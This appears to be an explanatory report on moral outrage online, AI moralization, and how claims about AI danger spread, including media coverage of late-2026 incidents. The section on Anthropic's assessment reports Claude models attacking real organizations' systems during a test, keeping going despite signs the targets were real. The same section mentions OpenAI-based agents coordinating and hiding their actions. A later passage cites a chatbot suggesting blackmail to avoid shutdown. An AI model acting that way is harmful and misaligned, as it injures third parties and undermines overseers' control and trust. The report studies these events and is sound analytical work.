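The effects are all less than one point, but they are fairly consistent. The dizzy dogs are the closest parallel to a new AI danger, because neither party had a position on them, and liberals and conservatives reacted alike. Some other results fit the theory less well. Share counts affected reactions to annoying posts about as much as reactions to bigoted ones, which Puryear and colleagues had not expected. In the gasoline experiment, a high share count also made people more inclined to reply with sadness, and did not increase personal attacks on the poster, who seemed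 to be a teenager. The role of fear is less certain than that of the share count, because the researchers measured people's sense of danger but did not vary it separately.

In the first experiment, a high share count made the issue in a tweet seem 0.43 points more dangerous, whether the tweet came from an ally or an opponent. But the high count did not significantly increase participants' intention to express outrage about the issue. Puryear and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought others were already dealing with the problem, or may have had no clear target to blame.

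### Overestimating other people's anger

People on social media also seem to overestimate how angry others are. Brady, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023). According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), they contacted people who had just tweeted about American politics and asked them, within 15 minutes of posting, how outraged and how happy they had felt. They then showed the tweets to 650 other people, who guessed what the posters had felt.

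The readers overestimated how outraged the writers were but judged their happiness more accurately. Readers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage more.

In follow-up experiments, the researchers showed people artificial feeds containing either more outraged or more neutral political tweets. People who saw the outraged feed thought the average user was more outraged, and based this judgment on a few especially furious tweets. They also thought new outraged posts were more appropriate for the platform. If people copy what seems normal, as they did in the simulated Twitter experiments, they may be copying a level of anger that few of their peers feel. Brady and colleagues also found that overestimating outrage made people think political groups were more extreme and disliked each other more.

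These findings depend on authors reporting their own feelings accurately. Some authors may also write more angrily than they feel, in which case readers are interpreting the words correctly. In an interview republished by Nordot, Brady said early data suggested that such exaggeration could not fully explain the result, but that the study was not designed to separate it from misreading by readers.

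Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found a processing error that had duplicated observations in the original paper's first three studies. After correcting it, he still reproduced every reported effect. He reanalyzed the same data, so a new sample could still give a different result.

The users in the Twitter audit were also judging how angry other people's tweets were, so overperception may have led them to overestimate the anger in both feeds. The difference between the feeds is probably more reliable, especially since Milli and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4 rated the tweets instead.

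If people make the same mistake about AI, they could come to believe that the parties are bitterly divided over it while most Democrats and Republicans still agree. An ordinary poll would miss this because it covers only people's own opinions. Pollsters would also need to ask Democrats and Republicans what they think the other party's supporters believe.

### Outrage and false news

Outrage helps false stories travel at least as much as it helps true ones. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analyzed about a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, using professional ratings to separate trustworthy news sources from unreliable ones. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for unreliable sources. When the researchers compared reliable and unreliable links posted by the same users, the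 odds were still 1.57 times as high for the unreliable ones.

Links that provoked more outrage were also shared more, whether or not the source was reliable. This alone doesn't show that outrage caused the sharing, because Puryear and colleagues found that wide sharing also provokes outrage. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 730 participants, who were more willing to share headlines chosen to provoke outrage than milder ones. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

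In a second experiment, with 745 people, anger did not significantly affect how well they told true headlines from false ones. McLoughlin and colleagues think that people sometimes share outrageous stories for reasons other than accuracy, such as showing which side they are on. If so, reminding people to check the facts may not help much. On Facebook, people were also more likely to share links without opening them if the links had more "angry" reactions. The same was true of other emotional reactions, so this finding probably reflects emotion in general.

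### Why switching off the algorithm changed so little

Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. Milli and colleagues report that this had no significant effect on affective polarization (hostility toward the other party), measured between two weeks and three months later. If ranked feeds were a major cause of this hostility, it should have fallen after a few months without one. Piccardi and colleagues note that changing how much people saw from sources on their own side had no detectable effect on polarization either. In a companion paper, researchers reported that reshared posts spread political news without measurably changing what people believed.

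These results are strong evidence against the idea that switching off a ranking algorithm would quickly make Americans like each other more, because the researchers changed real feeds on two of the world's largest platforms and waited much longer than a week.

A later experiment on X helps explain why. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

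Turning on X's ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right. Gauthier and colleagues report that users who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. Switching feeds had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, and a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* adds that affective polarization did not change either.

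The table compares the field experiments.

| Change to the feed | Platform and duration | Opinions on issues | Feelings toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked to chronological | Facebook and Instagram, up to three months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Ranked to chronological | X, seven weeks | No comparable shift | No measurable change |
| Chronological to ranked | X, seven weeks | Moved to the right | No measurable change |
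| Fewer hostile partisan posts | X, one week | Not tested | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| More hostile partisan posts | X, one week | Not tested | 2.5 degrees colder |

The results conflict less than they appear to. A chronological feed still contains every angry post from the accounts someone follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts. Someone who joined Facebook years before the 2020 election could also have already followed accounts that its algorithm recommended. Turning the algorithm off would not remove those accounts, so the Meta experiments could not measure any influence the algorithm had already had.

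The timing of the surveys may matter too. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after each tweet, Piccardi and colleagues surveyed them the day after their experiment ended, and the Meta researchers waited weeks or months. Hostile posts may make people colder toward the other party for only a few hours or days. If so, the Meta results are the better guide to lasting change.

Experiments on individual users also leave everyone else's behavior unchanged. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for a ranked one. If likes teach people to express outrage, much of the algorithm's influence could come through what people write, and an experiment that changes only the reader's feed would miss it. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Researchers could do so by changing the ranking for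 entire communities and tracking what their members post. Until then, the possibility is a reason to be cautious about the null results, but it isn't evidence that ranked feeds polarize people.

The finding most relevant to AI may be that people's opinions on issues changed while their party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues may be easier to change than political identities. Many people's views on AI are newer than their views on immigration, so they may be even easier to change. A feed could shift them by introducing people to activists who oppose or support AI regulation, whether or not they sound angry. This would widen the party gap only if it affected the two parties' supporters differently.

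## How moralized is public talk about AI, and how much of it do people see?

News headlines about AI are about as moralized as those about vaccines. Most Americans who oppose a particular use of AI say they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial, but these opponents are a minority. On TikTok and YouTube, videos by people who enjoy AI or use it to find a job far outnumber videos by its critics, who talk more about stolen art than about human extinction.

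### Measuring moral opposition

The most direct evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. In their first study, they measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, using the Corpus of Contemporary American English. They found AI was about as moralized as vaccines and genetically modified food, both of which are well known for drawing moral opposition. Moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

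This measure is relative, so AI could score as high as vaccines even if most headlines about both were practical. Moral language also isn't always hostile, as in a headline about a company's promise to build AI responsibly.

The next studies directly asked representative samples of Americans what they thought of several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. The researchers looked for three signs that an opponent's view was moral. The first was consequence insensitivity, or opposing the use whatever its effects. The second was quantity insensitivity, or thinking a little of something is as wrong as a lot, so that a magazine with one AI illustration is as bad as a magazine full of them. The third was universalism, the belief that something is wrong everywhere, even in a country where everyone accepts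 it. Most opponents showed all three signs.

If just over half of the people who oppose a use of AI do so regardless of its consequences, this group makes up about 22% of the public for the least popular use and 3% for the most popular. The true share of opponents who do so depends on the use. In an early version of the paper, most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of the fourth use in the survey.

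People may also say that nothing would change their mind just to stress how strongly they feel. A survey of 2,357 American adults by Simon Friis and James Riley suggests that much resistance to AI is more flexible. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. Resistance persisted for a small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

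The two results are compatible because Friis and Riley also surveyed the many people with no moral objection, while the figures on consequence insensitivity cover only people who already opposed a use. Firm opposition seems to come from a minority of people and to concern a minority of uses. Some of the remaining resistance in the Harvard survey may also have been practical, because someone worried about unemployment has no reason to worry less when AI gets better and cheaper.

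### One attitude or many?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people have separate opinions about each use of AI or one general attitude. They used structural equation modeling, which estimates how many hidden variables are needed to explain the pattern in people's answers. A single variable explained the answers best, and the researchers interpret it as a general moral sentiment about AI. If people had opposed AI art out of concern for artists and legal AI out of concern about bad advice, their answers about the two might have been largely unrelated. Moralizers mostly defended their views in practical terms, but the researchers suspect that moral intuitions come first and the reasons later.

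Their model can't establish that order. Someone who distrusts AI companies has one coherent reason to oppose everything those companies make. People who cite practical problems may do so because the problems bother them, even if they also have moral objections.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that people distinguish sharply between uses of AI, with ratings ranging from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Each of 589 Americans judged 12 items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI. They ticked whether each item was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. These five qualities predicted the ratings very accurately. The researchers checked this by predicting each item's rating from a model based on the other 99.

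Both papers can be right, because one explains why people differ in their views of AI and the other explains why those views vary by use. But the results count against the idea that practical considerations are only a disguise, because perceived risks and benefits help predict what the public will accept. Perceived dishonesty and unnaturalness also help predict it, and these are closer to the complaint that AI work is fake.

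### Does moral opposition change what people do?

For the last study, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back after gaps of 75 and 573 days to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each standard deviation increase in a person's earlier moralization score. For example, if people with average scores used AI 50 times, people one standard deviation higher would use it 29 times. If scores follow a bell curve, someone at that higher level moralizes AI more than about five-sixths of the population.

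The long delay makes it unlikely that people were just inventing a moral excuse for how they had behaved in the task, but it doesn't prove that morality caused the behavior. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, so strong moralizers may also have had less practice with the tools or trusted their accuracy less.

The 42% reduction also suggests that moral discomfort leads many people to use AI less without giving it up. However, someone one standard deviation above the average may not oppose AI outright, and full opponents may refuse to use it at all.

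### Is it a mistake to moralize AI?

Inzlicht argues in *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026) that moralization makes people ignore evidence, forgo benefits and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". The piece announces a talk for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate in universities. He would prefer people to moralize as little as possible and to keep their moral judgments responsive to evidence. He worries that morality based on fixed rules can lead people badly astray and leave them no way to discover it. For instance, majorities in many countries have condemned homosexuality, and evidence that it harms nobody can't refute a rule that was never based on harm.

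*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarizes research linking moral conviction to intolerance of opposing views, but also to political and civic engagement and resistance to majority influence. Such engagement and resistance are useful for a small group trying to regulate a rich industry.

The best argument for moralizing about AI is that some objections to it really are about right and wrong. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) examines the artists' protest movement and concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labor theft. If that is correct, it doesn't matter that the pictures are good or that millions of people enjoy them. Most people would likewise be unmoved by evidence that slavery was profitable, and few would call that irrational.

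According to Inzlicht's introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a rule-based objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and moralization. She wants people who moralize AI to stay in the debate, but she thinks they need to be accurate, because AI companies have far more money and lobbyists than their critics and can easily dismiss a complaint that gets the facts wrong.

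Consequence insensitivity can't settle this argument, because the survey questions would class a principled abolitionist as insensitive as readily as a crank. Asking opponents whether they would change their minds if the facts behind their objection changed would be more informative. An artist who objects to theft should object less if a company trained its model only on pictures by artists who had agreed and been paid. If the artist still objected just as much, Inzlicht's criticism would be much stronger.

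His criticism applies most strongly to claims about danger, since these are predictions that tests can support or undermine. But moral opponents who would still oppose AI if it were proven safe are, by their own account, not opposing it because of the danger, so it would be a mistake to count them as people worried about AI risk.

### What TikTok and YouTube viewers see

*Memes > Doom*, a study by the newsletter Free Systems, examines what people see about AI as they scroll, which surveys and headlines can't show. The researchers searched TikTok and YouTube for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and collected about 25,000 videos from 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. They transcribed the speech and used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, to classify each video by relevance, attitude and topic. They set the models' confidence thresholds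 by checking samples by hand.

Videos by "adopters", who embrace AI or simply use it, outnumbered those by "resisters" about 3 to 1. The table shows what each side's videos were about, weighted by views. The last column is a rough calculation, not published by Free Systems, that assumes the 3-to-1 ratio also applies to views.

| Topic | Share of that side's views | Approximate share of both sides' views |
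|---|---|---|
| **Adopters** | | |
| AI memes and effects | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | 11% |
| Education and learning | 8% | 6% |
| AI companionship | 4% | 3% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | 1% |
| **Resisters** | | |
| Creative theft | 22% | 6% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | 5% |
| Job losses | 13% | 3% |
| General hatred of AI | 13% | 3% |
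| Existential risk | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centers | 6% | 2% |

AI-made entertainment, such as dancing pandas, got roughly 16 times as many views as content about existential risk. An earlier study of YouTube, *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), also found that videos about creative and entertaining uses of AI tended to get more views, likes and comments, while technical and future-oriented ones appealed to a niche audience.

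The videos about creative theft come closest to a moral movement. Their makers use hashtags such as #stopAIart, encourage people to commission human artists and coordinate requests for platforms to remove AI content. Many of the videos about job losses also blame people such as Mark Zuckerberg or "Silicon Valley tech bros". In one of the general attacks, a TikTok user says that anyone who uses AI is immoral.

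The popular videos about existential risk have a different tone. Free Systems' examples of them sound more fearful than outraged, though it did not measure either emotion. Many of the videos are clips of warnings from famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of such researchers' views. One example is about the danger of Anthropic's Mythos model getting into the wrong hands, and another warns that AI can be demonic.

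Among the resister topics, creative theft, job losses and general hatred of AI most obviously involve blame. If every video on these topics expressed outrage and no other video did, outrage would account for about 12% of the views in the table. The real figure could be higher or lower, but this estimate would have to be very far off for outrage to be what people typically see about AI on these platforms.

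### How far to trust the 3-to-1 ratio

The ratio depends on which keywords the researchers chose. They would have found more adopters with a longer list of enthusiastic terms, and they would have missed an AI-generated panda video with either list if its maker never mentioned AI. Searching for positive and negative terms also tends to leave out neutral videos, so we can't use the sample to estimate how much of all AI content takes a side.

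Language models can misjudge videos too, especially from a transcript, which leaves out the pictures and much of the sarcasm. Free Systems' hand checks should have caught some of these errors. It is harder to decide what should count as a positive video. Someone who posts an AI-made meme is using the technology, but may have no opinion about it or may be making fun of it. Without memes and effects, the ratio falls from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. Adopters are still ahead, but not by enough to prove that the backlash is imaginary.

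The 3-to-1 ratio is better evidence of what is circulating than of what the audience thinks, and Free Systems acknowledges that it doesn't mean people feel positive about AI overall. One reader of the article commented that a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that viewers loved. Platforms may also push AI videos at people who would rather not see them, and the study doesn't separate paid creators from people posting for fun.

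A small share of views can still represent many people. If existential risk accounted for 2% of 2 billion views, it would have 40 million views, although many could come from the same enthusiasts. A dramatic event could change the proportions quickly, as the popularity of the Mythos story suggests.

### Few people open an article about AI

People rarely read about AI in depth on the web, at least in early 2025. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, analyzed nearly 2.5 million page visits by 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing. The researchers searched the text of the pages for AI-related terms and trained a model to separate passing mentions from substantial ones.

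During March 2025, 93% of the participants visited at least one page that mentioned AI, and the typical person among them did so 60 times. Most of these mentions were trivial, such as a product description on a shopping site or a link to Meta's AI tool at the side of a Facebook page. Only 49% visited a page that focused on AI or showed an active interest in it, and the typical person in this group visited three. These pages included chatbots as well as articles about them.

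News played an even smaller part. About half of participants (52%) opened a news page containing an AI-related term, but only 8% opened an article that discussed AI in depth. Even those articles were often not about danger. Pew's examples are a story about the stock market and Nvidia's chips, one about Hollywood celebrities petitioning Trump over copyright, and one about a chatbot that had falsely accused a man of a serious crime.

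So the moralized headlines in the corpus may have had few readers. But someone who sees a dozen headlines about AI stealing artists' work could absorb the message without opening an article. Some of the passing mentions that Pew found were sidebar headlines next to unrelated stories.

The study also left out many of the places where people are most likely to encounter outrage, including apps, television, pages that require a login and personalized feeds such as TikTok's. It is more than a year and a half old, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to how many people read about the AI hacks of September 2026. The study is still useful as a warning against judging what the public sees by what journalists and AI researchers read.

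### From angry artists to AI risk

The first step in the hypothesis is that people word claims about AI in moral terms. A vocal minority does, but this is much less true of claims about catastrophe. Much of the organized anger on TikTok is about whether AI art is theft, and many of the occupations people want to protect from AI, such as clergy and therapists, involve human care. These objections are about fairness and authenticity, and would remain even if every AI system were perfectly safe.

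Anger about art could still affect opinions about AI risk indirectly. If people have one general moral attitude to AI, as Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggest, someone angry about stolen drawings may become more receptive to warnings about extinction. But someone who sees image generators as plagiarism machines may instead find it hard to believe that the same technology could threaten humanity, and may dismiss the warnings as advertising. Researchers could test this by showing people videos about creative theft and then asking them about catastrophic risk.

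## What happens to claims about AI danger and capability as they spread?

Two prominent claims about AI from late 2026 lost important details as they spread, but the changes did not always make them more alarming. Reporters covering Anthropic's hacking incidents left out some facts that made the company look better and others that made it look worse. The rumor that AI had broken the internet's encryption did become more frightening, mostly before anyone had published a document to check it against. These two cases were chosen for their prominence, so they can't prove that most claims change this way. Experiments suggest that frightening headlines make people more concerned about catastrophe, at least in the short term.

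### From an assessment to a "likely crime"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake they were online, and they attacked real systems.

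The company had disclosed three of the incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun the models from different points in the incidents with different evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers gave it clearer evidence that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that the internet was real, but carried on in most reruns.

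Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company called the incidents serious and acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not warned of misbehavior this severe.

More reassuringly, the assessment also found that the models did not pursue any goal beyond the exercise, coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. When researchers recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models were still willing to do so about 30% of the time. These findings are Anthropic's judgment of its own products, and the company has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate the incidents.

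A fair one-sentence summary might be that AI models, wrongly told they were in a simulation, ignored signs that their environment was real and harmed other organizations while trying to complete a test. That is too long for most headlines, and editors shortened the story in very different ways.

CBS News ran the mildest headline, *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. The model was online because of a setup mistake. The incident was serious because the model then broke into other people's systems, which the headline leaves out. KSL's headline for a Reuters story, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, mentions both the hacking and the company's failure to notice it.

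*The Register*, a technology news site, went further in a story that Slashdot, a technology news forum, shared as *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026). The opening sentence is more careful than the headline, describing an incident that "would qualify as a crime if perpetrated by a person". The headline drops that condition and presents the AI as the criminal. The opening sentence also mentions the possibility of AI improving itself until "it kills everyone", which connects a botched test to human extinction before explaining what happened.

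The word "rogue" also changes the story. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* covered the first three incidents about a week before the assessment came out. "Rogue" suggests a model that has turned against its makers or developed its own plans. Anthropic's researchers found nearly the opposite problem, with models pursuing the assigned task too single-mindedly. Both are dangerous, but a reader who imagines a rebellion will look for different solutions from one who imagines an employee willing to do anything to hit a target.

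The body of the Reuters story is more accurate than most of the headlines. It explains both problems that Anthropic identified and says that a mistake had given the models access to the internet. But it does not mention that the models had been told they were in a simulation, or that they had hidden nothing. It ends with a separate hack, in which about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models acted as a coordinated swarm and often tried to hide what they had done. A hurried reader could easily think that Claude had done the same.

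Reuters also made an omission in Anthropic's favor. It repeated the label "operational failure" for the earlier incidents without mentioning that the company had just withdrawn that explanation. The reporter was probably not trying to provoke or protect anyone. The assessment is as long as a short book and the first version of the story appeared the same day, so some qualifications were bound to be left out.

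It is also unclear whom people blame after reading the different versions. Anthropic's own word, "recklessness", already implies that the model did something wrong. Its customers might reasonably blame the company, which ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released products, or the outside partner that built the tests. A headline about a crime by an AI contains plenty of moral language, but it may make readers angry at the software rather than at a company that can be fined or a politician who can be voted out.

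### A rumor looking for a document

The encryption claim spread in the opposite order. The rumor came first, then the headlines, and the primary document last.

Much of the rumor concerned RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard that relies on mathematical problems too hard for today's computers. At the end of November 2026, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the web page for an expert group's still-unpublished statement. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Elon Musk then said he had heard "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA. On November 30, Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing the claims.

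In the full version of Tangermann's headline, the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked", though it was checking a rumor rather than issuing a warning. A cautious agency would look into a rumor this serious even if it thought the rumor was probably false, but readers who learned of the review could take it as confirmation of the rumor.

That evening, Anthropic published papers about theoretical weaknesses in new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The papers had nothing to do with RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the announcement a "total nothing burger" in his subtitle. He reported that Anthropic's shares had risen by more than 15% on Monday, apparently because investors thought the company had a model powerful enough to break the internet.

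The story was already frightening, but it had no obvious villain until Walsh (2026) blamed people at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, a post on his personal blog, he argued that they know how much damage their vague warnings cause, and called their actions "nefarious". The rise in the share price shows that a company can profit from rumors about its capabilities, but not that it started them on purpose.

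On Wednesday, December 2, the US government announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. These were separate from the findings in Monday's papers, so anyone who had decided that the whole scare was empty had reason to reconsider.

According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because a weakness can be serious enough to start replacing encryption now even if nobody can exploit it yet. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the apparently mixed messages left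 even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings and posted about them on X that night. Torpey (2026) quotes the exchange in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*. Prince called the discovery "a big deal" that he could not yet explain. The government had said the discoveries affected "some cryptography", but when a user asked what was affected, Prince answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Asked whether RSA-2048 had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the post. At about two in the morning he added that "we're not doomed".

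Prince's posts are alarming, but they don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, so they contain no outrage as Brady and colleagues defined it. The claim still spread, which fits the possibility that fear alone can make some claims about AI spread.

### What Bitcoin's fall can and can't show

Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, so its price is a rough indication of how seriously investors took the rumor. The table combines prices from Torpey and The Rupture Brief.

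| Time | What people had heard | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday night, December 2 | Prince's first warnings | About $59,300 |
| Thursday morning, December 3 | Prince's assurance that "we have time" | About $50,900 |
| Saturday, December 5 | A report that RSA-2048 was unbroken | About $43,300 |
| Later on Saturday | The AI companies' joint statement | Briefly near $44,700, then back down |

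Bitcoin had fallen about 14% by Thursday morning, and cryptocurrencies together lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Torpey's headline credits Prince with sparking the sell-off. The timing fits, but traders were also reacting to the government's warnings and to transfers from four Bitcoin accounts that had been untouched since about 2010. More than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money were closed out, which probably forced further sales. Bitcoin had also been falling for months. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, puts its loss since September 4 at more than 40%. Traders may also sell because they expect others to panic, so a falling price doesn't prove that they believed the rumor.

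On Thursday evening, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048. Even so, Bitcoin had fallen another 15% by Saturday.

Bitcoin owners could accept that RSA-2048 was safe and still have a reason to sell. The report refuted the most popular version of the rumor, but Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which is a different system. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, had suggested in a hastily written blog post that widely used elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Other experts were skeptical, partly because the NSA had dropped one of these curves from its own list of approved methods years earlier.

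The primary document, a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, did not appear until Saturday morning. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. But the companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name any algorithm, to avoid helping attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy meant that outsiders could not settle the argument about Bitcoin.

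Even a short, carefully worded statement produced very different headlines. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) led with the reassurance. *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) led with the discovery and left out both the word "some" and the reassurance. Both headlines are true, but someone who saw only Johnson's might think there was no hurry to replace old encryption, while someone who saw only MacDonald's might worry about their bank account. An unnamed US official tried to calm worried readers by telling Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food".

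Sabin sees a pattern in such episodes, in which rumors of a breakthrough spread, prominent people amplify them, and officials scramble to calm people a few days later. In October, for example, flaws in the programming language PHP set off fears that much of the internet would go dark, but they turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. Sabin worries that fewer people will believe the next warning, even if the threat is as bad as it sounds. That is plausible, though people could also conclude from repeated scares that AI is getting more dangerous. Surveying the same people before and after each scare could show which happens.

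### Paying for warnings

Some people spread claims about AI danger as part of an organized campaign. Videos about existential risk get only a small share of the views that AI videos receive, so safety groups have begun to hire people who already have an audience.

*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 *Washington Post* story carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes how the British nonprofit ControlAI pays established YouTubers to make videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The videos on ControlAI's own channel got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million.

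Other groups are doing similar work. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The eight-week Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, trained experienced creators, including one who had recently switched from making videos about books. The program required 60% of what they made during it to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as extinction.

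These creators also learn which wording attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

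This anecdote is useful because the title changed while the video stayed the same. But it isn't a controlled experiment. YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason, and people are more likely to talk about title changes that worked than ones that didn't. If the title did make the difference, the effect was far larger than the 13% per word found in research on moral contagion. However, that figure is for shares rather than views, and "murder" makes the story sound more dangerous as well as more immoral.

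The presenter of a sponsored video may not believe its message. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind *SciShow*, told the *Post* that he takes many views on AI seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of his viewers may have reached the same conclusion after watching the sponsored episode. It has 1.8 million views, but that count doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

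### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

Each side in this argument has a name for the other. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to lead to disaster, and the word is mostly an insult. An "accelerationist" wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Some accelerationists proudly call their philosophy "effective accelerationism", while critics use "accelerationist" to suggest recklessness.

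Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Donald Trump call AI safety advocates in general "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they accuse these advocates of obstructing American progress and of promoting regulation that would help Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

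Sacks is right that wealthy donors pay for some of the warnings. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. But he overstates the campaign's effect on the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors had created the public's dislike of AI, people would presumably worry most about existential risk.

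The labels also hide disagreements within each camp. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he thinks many of them are "too cozy" with those companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt the companies. The same advocates are also accused of obstructing progress, which is nearly the opposite complaint.

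The argument over AI risk became more bitter after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Industry insiders, including OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

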